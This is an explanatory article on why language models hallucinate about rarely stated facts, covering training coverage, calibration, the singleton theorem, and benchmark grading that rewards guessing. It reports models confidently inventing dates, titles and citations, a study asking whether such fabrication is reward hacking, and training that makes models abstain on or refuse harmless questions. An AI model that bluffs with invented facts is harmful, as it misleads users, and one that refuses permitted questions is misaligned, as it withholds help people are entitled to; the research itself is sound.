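# Knowledge gaps in language models: simplified answers, avoided questions and misplaced confidence

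## What a knowledge gap is and how it appears in answers

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them factual questions on many subjects. Some answers are more reliable than others. A model's training data may include one fact in thousands of documents and another on a single web page or not at all. A model has a knowledge gap when it cannot reliably answer a question from its training alone, either because it did not store the fact during training or because it fails to recall it.

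A knowledge gap can be hard to see in a single answer. In a small test from May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's own birthday (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The prompt asked for a day and month "if you know", so the model was free not to answer. In three attempts, it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A user who asked once would have seen a date in the requested format, and only repeating the question showed that the answers were inconsistent. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

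### Where a model's facts come from

Developers make such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets a little better at predicting each next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text has no labels marking statements true or false, so the network gets only examples of fluent writing. It picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict words. A network that predicts well after the words "the capital of France is" has Paris encoded somewhere in its weights. Engineers also call the weights parameters, so whatever a model can state from them alone, with no search engine or document to consult, is its parametric knowledge.

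Next, in post-training, developers train the network further so that it responds to users as an assistant should. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, was pretrained to acquire language capabilities and then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Roughly, pretraining supplies most of what a model can recall, and post-training strongly influences what it does when recall fails.

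How much a model can recall depends heavily on coverage, the amount of training text relevant to a fact or topic, and people write more about some topics than others. Einstein's birthday appears in print many times, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes this pattern as a power law, in which a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

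Suppose the most written-about subject has a million mentions, the second has half as many, the third has a third as many, and so on down the ranking. The thousandth subject then has a thousand mentions, and the millionth has one. Long-tail knowledge consists of the many facts near the bottom of this ranking. Few people care about any one of them, but there are so many that most users will eventually ask about some.

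### Four sources of a gap

The most obvious cause of a knowledge gap is that a fact rarely appears in the model's training text. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, because their training text repeats them so often. The leading models now largely agree with each other on common factual questions, so *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses rarely stated facts as a harder test of what models remember.

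*RPDR* (2026), a system for answering long-tail (rare-fact) questions, counts a question as long-tail if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold. That rule misses obscure facts about famous people. For example, SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, includes one about the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. He is among the best-known figures in Mexican history, but mostly for other things. When a model fails on a rare fact, it often substitutes a more popular one, which is part of why the error reads so smoothly.

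Whole languages and places can be thinly covered too. In August 2026, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites and Spanish, in second place, at 6.0%. Training text may lean further still. For *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), researchers had models generate 100,000 stretches of text each and counted the languages. English took a much larger share than it has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. (The estimate is indirect, since a model's free output need not mirror what went in.)

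The differences become extreme among languages with less text. *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for the software that cuts text into pieces for a model, uses a training mixture with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil to mimic the imbalance in real datasets. The available text may also lack variety. *FineWeb2* (2025) documents a web collection that covers 1,868 pairings of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A model could learn to write such a language passably but learn almost nothing about the politics or cooking of its speakers.

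In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tried to measure local knowledge separately from language skill. They collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from regional exams, and translated each into English. Four commercial models averaged about 84% on widely documented facts about a place and about 69% on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or minor historical figures.

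Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" when 23 models, taken together, do no better on it than random guessing, whether it is asked in the original language or in English. Of the questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark overall, compared with 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria. The exams differ in difficulty from country to country, so these figures are not a ranking of countries. Most of the 23 models are also smaller open models, so the best systems may well answer some of the knowledge-dark questions.

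This kind of gap can also appear in one language and not another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes a question that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi but often got wrong in Hebrew. The model used the same weights in both languages, so the fact was stored in them.

Models also lack knowledge of recent events because each has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text stops. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, so the model was already more than four months behind at release. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because different training stages used text of different ages. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable because some models state an early date and then hallucinate about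 events long after their real cutoff. Training text probably also contains little about events shortly before the cutoff, since most writing about them appears later.

Finally, some material never reaches the training data. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what to leave alone, and limits its load on servers, so highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented. Other collections exclude text on principle. *Common Corpus* (2025) takes only openly licensed material, so a model trained only on it would miss most recent novels and journalism. Much other information, such as an unlisted birthday, was never public. Without access to the training data, it is hard to tell whether a fact was missing from it or just rare. DeepSeek-V3's three dates are equally consistent with the birthday appearing once in its training text and with it never appearing.

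### Six answers to one question

The year in which Adam Kalai completed his doctoral dissertation is obscure but known: 2001. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the dissertation's title. All three invented one and added a wrong year: ChatGPT gave 2002, DeepSeek 2005 and Meta's Llama 2007. These are confident errors, one of six ways a model might respond when asked for the year. The wordings below are illustrative.

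| Response | Possible wording | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "2001." | The year, though nothing in the wording guarantees it |
| Wrong and confident | "2005." | A falsehood, with no cue to check it |
| Wrong and hedged | "I think it was 2005, but I'm not certain." | A falsehood, with a reason to check it |
| True but coarse | "In the early 2000s." | Something true, perhaps too vague to use |
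| Abstention | "I don't know." | No year, but a reason to look elsewhere |
| Policy refusal | "I can't share personal details about individuals." | That a rule applies, and nothing about what the model could recall |

The top two rows are hard to tell apart. Models newer than DeepSeek-V3 also give answers of the second kind. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. One answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another was a closed-end investment fund, and the third was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance.

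A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I think" or "possibly". It can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one, in which case the user may check the answer needlessly. A model can also lower an answer's granularity, or how specific it is, until the answer is safe, such as by giving a birthday as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". A date like "the early 2000s" is specific enough to estimate how senior a researcher is, but useless for a citation. The user also cannot tell from the phrase whether the model could have given the exact year but treated a rough date as sufficient.

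Abstention and policy refusal both leave the user without an answer, so a hurried reader may confuse them. A model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and it gives a policy refusal when a rule forbids the answer, whether or not it has the knowledge. A user should try another source after an abstention, while a policy refusal reveals something about the developer's rules.

How much a model knows only partly determines which of these responses it favors. In OpenAI's published SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. When it did answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini. The two models' knowledge may not be quite equal, since gpt-5-thinking-mini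 perhaps abstained on some questions it would have got right. Still, a user would have seen most of its gaps as admissions that it didn't know, whereas o4-mini's gaps would have appeared as false statements.

### What a stated confidence is worth

Hedges are useful only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives fifty answers, each with 80% confidence. If forty are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only twenty-five are right, it is overconfident, and a user who relied on the 80% would encounter twenty-five errors instead of the expected ten. Calibration is less precise for words such as "probably", because a reader may take them to indicate a different level of confidence than the model uses them for.

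A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it picked a random date for every birthday and gave its confidence as 1 in 365, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, and its answers would be useless but not misleading. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be on each question. This harder case of partial knowledge is common for rarely mentioned facts.

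### When a weak answer has another cause

A vague, simple or evasive reply sometimes means that the model has run out of knowledge, but it can have other causes. One is a rule about the topic. Under the safeguards that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes, many cybersecurity and biology questions go automatically to less capable models once a filter flags them, so a thinner answer there may reflect the routing and not the limits of Fable 5.2. Post-training can have a similar effect without any such rule. Badhe and colleagues report that it can teach models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, and to refuse harmless ones, because training penalizes a wrong answer more than a cautious one. An answer may also be short because the user asked for a short one.

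A model can give an out-of-date answer even when it has learned the newer information. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models had learned the changes. Many could give the new arrangement when the question mentioned the reform, but most of those still answered from the old map when it didn't. On one group of units that the reform had merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt included no date. A tester who never mentioned the reform would have concluded that the models lacked the new information, when many models had learned it but defaulted to the old map, perhaps because so much older text describes it.

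Readers can also mistake a confident answer for knowledge. In the birthday test, a model gave a specific, fluent, confident reply even though it evidently did not know the fact. The wording of a single answer is therefore weak evidence of either knowledge or ignorance. It takes experiments to determine when a simple or evasive answer indicates ignorance and when it comes from something else, such as a rule, a habit from training, or a judgment about what the user wanted.

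## Theory: why rarely stated facts lead to errors and guesses

The most developed theory of why models guess comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, who were all at OpenAI at the time, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026. The first of its two largely separate parts is a theorem about pretraining, which predicts that models will make false statements about rarely mentioned facts even when the training text contains no errors. The second is a proposed explanation, based on grading, for why guessing survives the later training that should remove it.

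### From writing text to judging it

A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce. It can therefore serve as a crude validity detector that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high probability and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model is a poor detector, and its probabilities roughly match its training text, it must produce many errors when it writes.

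Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, such as all well-formed statements about birthdays. X is split into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts. The training text has distribution p, and the model has learned the distribution p̂ ("p-hat"). Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

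The detector takes a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts are valid ones, as common in the test as they are in the training text, and half are errors, all equally likely. The detector accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is what each error would get if the model spread its entire output evenly over the errors. The share of test texts that the detector labels wrongly is err_iiv. The last symbol, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text: it is the difference between the share of the model's output that the detector accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts. The theorem is then:

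err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the detector's two kinds of mistake, one of which is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the detector accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each false acceptance therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generated errors as it does to the detector's error rate on the test.

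Now suppose the detector rejects some valid statements, and these make up 10% of the test. They then make up 20% of the training text, because valid texts fill only half of the test. A model with a small δ must also produce rejected texts about 20% of the time. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and at most |V| of them are valid, so little of that output can be valid and the rest must be errors.

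One person's birthday provides a simple check of the theorem. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible statements, and a model with no information about the date gives each a probability of 1/365. One statement is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the detector rejects everything. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

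The argument would be weak if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining should keep it small. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model put too much of its output above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down a little would lower the loss, and if it put too little there, scaling them up would. δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ of zero, which is a weak form of calibration. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and the match worsened after post-training.

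### Facts that appear once

The theorem connects a language model's errors to a better-understood problem, why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn that "Greatings" is wrong, and models rarely misspell words. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare learning facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to sorting photographs of pets by the animals' birthdays, a task at which any algorithm would keep failing.

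Kalai and colleagues assume that each question about such "arbitrary facts" has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, it cannot have influenced the model, so their proof treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever the detector accepts or rejects, its expected error on that person is then exactly 1/2. The factor of 2 in the theorem turns this into 1, so every missing fact adds its full weight to the lower bound on errors. A fact's weight is how often its question comes up with an answer.

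The bound now depends on how much the training text left out. Nobody can observe this directly, but it can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing proposed and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next item drawn from a population will be of a kind not yet seen, such as a new species. The estimate is the share of items in the sample whose kind has appeared exactly once.

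This works because, when one item is removed from the sample, its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind. The share of one-offs is therefore the share of items that would have been new had they arrived last. Facts that appear only once are called "singletons" in *Nature* and "monofacts" in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). Work on an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, also uses "monofacts".

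Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on the N examples satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and ln is the natural logarithm. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

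The correction terms make that figure an approximation. With 100 million training statements about birthdays, of which 20 million concern people mentioned once, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points, leaving a floor of 18% if δ is zero. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the floor falls below 8%. Training sets are large, so 20% is a fair summary. It is also close to the best a calibrated model can do in this setting. Kalai and colleagues construct such a model, which memorizes every date it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else, and its error rate is also about 20%.

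In that construction, the model makes no errors on the birthdays that appeared once, because it has memorized them. All its errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. Whether a real network can recall something it has read once is a separate question, covered by models that treat recall as a signal against noise.

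The 20% is also a share of statements, not people. Celebrities account for many of the statements, so a training set with a singleton rate of 20% could mention most of its people only once. The theorem likewise weights errors by how often each question comes up, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people would see a much higher error rate than the bound suggests.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text, the hallucination rate rose from about zero in a nearly straight line. They then repeated some training examples, which increased miscalibration by making the model overconfident about them. Repeating 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The δ term allows for this result,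 because a model's hallucination rate can fall below the floor when the model departs from the statistics of its training text.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. It does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

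A model that always abstained would make no errors either. Suppose the training text answers a birthday question 90% of the time and contains "I don't know" the other 10%, while the model always outputs "I don't know". The detector accepts 100% of the model's output but only 10% of the training text, so δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. Such a model predicts text very badly, so pretraining would push it away from always abstaining. Post-training doesn't have this constraint, and Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that it could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

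Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination, using the 2024 version of the framework, which has no prompts. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only to the extent that it stops the model from saying anything new. The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fits birthdays well, but not a model that works out a new fact from ones it has read.

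Even with error-free text, rarity isn't the only cause of errors. Country capitals fit the bound, with a singleton rate of zero and few errors. Academic references should also have a low singleton rate, because authors publicize their work and most papers appear on several web pages, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

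An old type of language model that predicted each word from the previous two illustrates this kind of failure. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". It cannot distinguish the prompt that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

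In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) develop the storage problem into a theory. They assume that the model has seen every true fact and may reject everything else, which removes the difficulty behind the singleton bound and leaves only limited memory. They treat the model as a device that must store a list of random facts in as few bits as possible and then give each statement a confidence score.

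Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being moderately unsure of everything, would use the memory less efficiently. Accepting every fact and only one in a thousand falsehoods takes about 10 bits of memory per fact, and lowering that to one in a million takes about 20. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, so even a low rate of error means accepting many of them. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings, and in larger models fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real book numbers.

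Their result offers less hope for abstention than Kalai and colleagues' does. If a stored fact and a falsehood can have the same score, no confidence threshold will separate them, and a stricter threshold rejects more facts along with the falsehoods. The setting is idealized, though, and real facts share patterns that a model can use to store them in less space.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training should reduce hallucination, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way the field grades models encourages guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so answering scores higher whenever q is above zero.

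A model that guesses random dates for a thousand birthdays it doesn't know will get two or three right and about 997 wrong. A model that abstains on every question will get none right and none wrong. The guessing model ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gives users far more false answers.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general version: under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, because some answer must have a nonzero chance of being correct and abstaining has none. But the advantage of guessing can be tiny. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a decent chance of being right, and open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some information to go on. Guessing an unknown dissertation title gains almost nothing. The incentive to guess is strongest when a model has partial knowledge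 or the question has few possible answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common such grading is, including SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so even on WildBench an abstention may score lower than a partly invented answer.

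A benchmark can influence a model without being part of its training. Developers compare scores when they choose training data, architectures and methods, and a technique that reduces both errors and accuracy seems to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues don't expect another specialized hallucination test to solve the problem, because developers would weigh it against many other tests that reward guessing.

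### Setting a price on errors

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. The size of the deduction determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model with a probability q of being right can expect:

q − (1 − q)·L

This is positive when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L, which gives:

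L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) The table shows the expected score for an answer at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer only where the expected score is positive.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
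|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t points for "I don't know". If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

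Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The same model can then answer freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and developers would have to agree on one right level of caution for every use. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already use, so that cautious models are no longer at a disadvantage on the scores that matter most.

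They tested this with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. Without stated rules, the results resembled OpenAI's published ones, with o4-mini more accurate (20.6% against 16.0%) but making far more errors. When the models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Evidently, it had earlier abstained on some questions it could get right.

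A further experiment asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucination. The method had a model answer each question twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, it lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61% and that of xAI's Grok 4 from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated, it improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty, including zero. (How well models obey stated penalties is a separate matter: all four scored below zero at the two highest penalties without the method.)

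The gain at zero penalty came from a different version of the method, in which the model picked the better answer when the two disagreed instead of abstaining. Once errors lost a point, the original method improved scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that caution improves scores when errors are penalized, but weaker evidence that the improvement depends on stating the penalty in the prompt.

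Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a test with stated penalties is less like ordinary use than one without them. A model might follow the test's rules well and still misjudge how much an error would matter to a user who hasn't told it.

### What the theory implies about coarse answers

The theory sorts replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions, so a coarse answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't clearly fit any category. The preprint acknowledges that these categories are incomplete and that a speaker can also signal uncertainty by hedging or omitting details. The formulas still have some implications for coarse answers.

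Giving a vaguer answer does little to prevent errors when a model knows nothing about a fact. With a singleton rate of 20%, a model that memorizes what it has seen and guesses at random otherwise would be wrong about 19.9% of the time when asked for exact dates. It would be wrong about 18.3% of the time when asked only for the month, and 15% when asked for the season, because a random season is still wrong three times out of four. The lower bound is useless for the season question, because its second term subtracts 2/3 when a question has only three wrong answers. A coarse answer is much safer only if the model has partial information, which the assumption of random, unconnected facts rules out.

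Under the grading argument, the scoring rule determines how specific a model's answer should be. Imagine a model that is 30% sure of September 30 and 90% sure of autumn. If the grader accepts only exact dates, "September 30" earns 0.3 points on average and "autumn" earns nothing, so the model should give the date. Kalai and colleagues use the same two answers to illustrate how bluffs tend to be too specific. If the grader counted "autumn" as fully correct, it would earn 0.9 points on average and the model would have no reason to be more precise. In an intermediate case, suppose a correct date earns 1 point, a correct "autumn" earns 0.4 and any error loses 1 point. The date then has an expected score of −0.4, the season 0.26 and an abstention 0, so the season is the best answer.

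The theory therefore predicts that models shaped by strict right-or-wrong grading will give too few coarse answers, and that models will give more of them wherever a grader gives partial credit. A coarse answer would usually indicate partial knowledge, or a reward for safe answers, more than a complete gap in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues come close to this view when they say that, at a stated threshold t, a model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident", which could well be a season rather than an exact date. But they do not work out how to measure usefulness. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to single claims within a response, so that a model can flag one doubtful detail without abandoning the whole answer.

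### Is scoring really the cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that better incentives cannot fix hallucination because it is built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. According to the paper, a transformer must always produce a next word, and its probabilities reflect how often words occur together, not whether a statement is true. It also argues that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it has no internal way to tell what it knows. In the experiments, an external program that checked claims against a structured database and forced the model to abstain prevented all false answers.

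Part of this objection doesn't apply to Kalai and colleagues, who also trace the origin of hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and use incentives to explain why hallucinations persist. A model that has to produce words can still abstain, because "I don't know" is a sequence of words. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but contend that the model would only be copying a pattern, with no reliable way to tell when the pattern applies. This is a testable claim about what information a model's internal states contain. The external checker's success doesn't settle it, because showing that checking from outside can work doesn't rule out other methods.

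Another objection is that changing benchmarks may not change training much. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that a new scoring rule affects training directly only where developers also use the benchmark as training data. Otherwise, it affects training through developers' choices between models, which is slower and harder to verify. Using the penalties as training rewards can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which models trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 come to abstain so much that their accuracy stops improving.

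The hardest question is whether incentives cause the guessing at all. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions that asked for sources in law, science and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. If a model invents sources only because it cannot recall the real ones, it should behave much the same on the obscure and unanswerable questions, since it cannot give a correct citation for either. If training had rewarded fabrication, the model's behavior should differ between the two groups.

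Across twelve versions of openly available models, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in fully post-trained ones. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the original three base models. Both results would be expected if post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But the rise was not greatest in the conditions most likely to induce fabrication, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be, even after three more models were added to the analysis.

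Another, simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations will supply some whether or not it can recall real ones. Naboulsi concludes that incentives may be the cause, but that proving this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

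## How accuracy follows the amount of training text on a topic

The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate, but it doesn't estimate how often a fact must appear in the training text before a real network can recall it. Researchers can study this in models with public training text by counting how often the text covers a fact and then asking the model about it.

Training text covers some topics far more than others. The text that *LMEnt* (2025) documents mentions 7.3 million people, places and other entities. About 3.2 million of these have one to ten hyperlinks pointing to them, and only about 13,000 have more than 1,000.

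### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first large counts of this kind. They counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted any document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Software that matches names in a text to encyclopedia entries took about three weeks to process the 2.1 terabytes of training text. The count is rough, because when the researchers read 300 of the documents, about 40% were irrelevant. Another 33% contained enough to answer the question, and 27% contained something useful.

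The number of relevant documents in the training data predicted accuracy well. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, BLOOM-176B (an open model with 176 billion parameters) answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts.

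Counting the documents that mention the subject, or those that mention the answer, was less informative than counting the documents that mention both. Both single counts correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For example, millions of documents can mention a city without helping a model recall who designed its town hall.

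Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents cause the recall. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of coverage and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of C4. Then they trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion made little difference there. This is good evidence that documents cause recall of well-covered facts, though the second model's shorter training may explain a little of the drop. The experiment is much less informative about how a few extra documents would affect recall of a rare fact.

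Most commercial developers keep their training text private, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the Wikipedia page views of a question's subject to estimate how much training text covered it. Models were more accurate on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, three models, the smallest with 6 billion parameters and the largest a version of GPT-3, scored only 15% to 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects.

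Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose more steadily with model size, but slowly. If their trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents. No trend is reliable when extended that far, and the models date from 2022 or earlier. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small open model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared frequently in its training text as when it appeared rarely, but found no such effect in a smaller version. Extra text may therefore help only if a model has enough capacity to store the information.

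### A formula for size and coverage

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and coverage in one formula. They asked 38 models (a few were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off) for scholarly references on 24 topics. The topics formed six groups of four, mostly running from broad to narrow. The education group was "education", "girls education", "school dropout" and "school dropout prevention in rural areas". OpenAlex, a free index of scholarship, lists 5.9 million works on the first and 32 on the last.

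Each model had to list ten references per topic. SourceVerify, an automated service, searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications. A matching detail raises the score, a contradicted one lowers it, and an unconfirmed one counts as zero. Details that the model omitted are left out of the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right title (weight 0.25), authors (0.20) and journal (0.15), but the wrong year (0.15) and no identifier. The score is then (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.60. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. A reference's quality is the product of its two scores.

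Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors tested it without using Smith's ratings. The service agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time and never accepted an invented reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper that the model had cited with at least one mistake.

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. All 16 are "dense", which means that they use all their parameters for every word:

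quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀ P + 0.46·log₁₀ S − 5.19)

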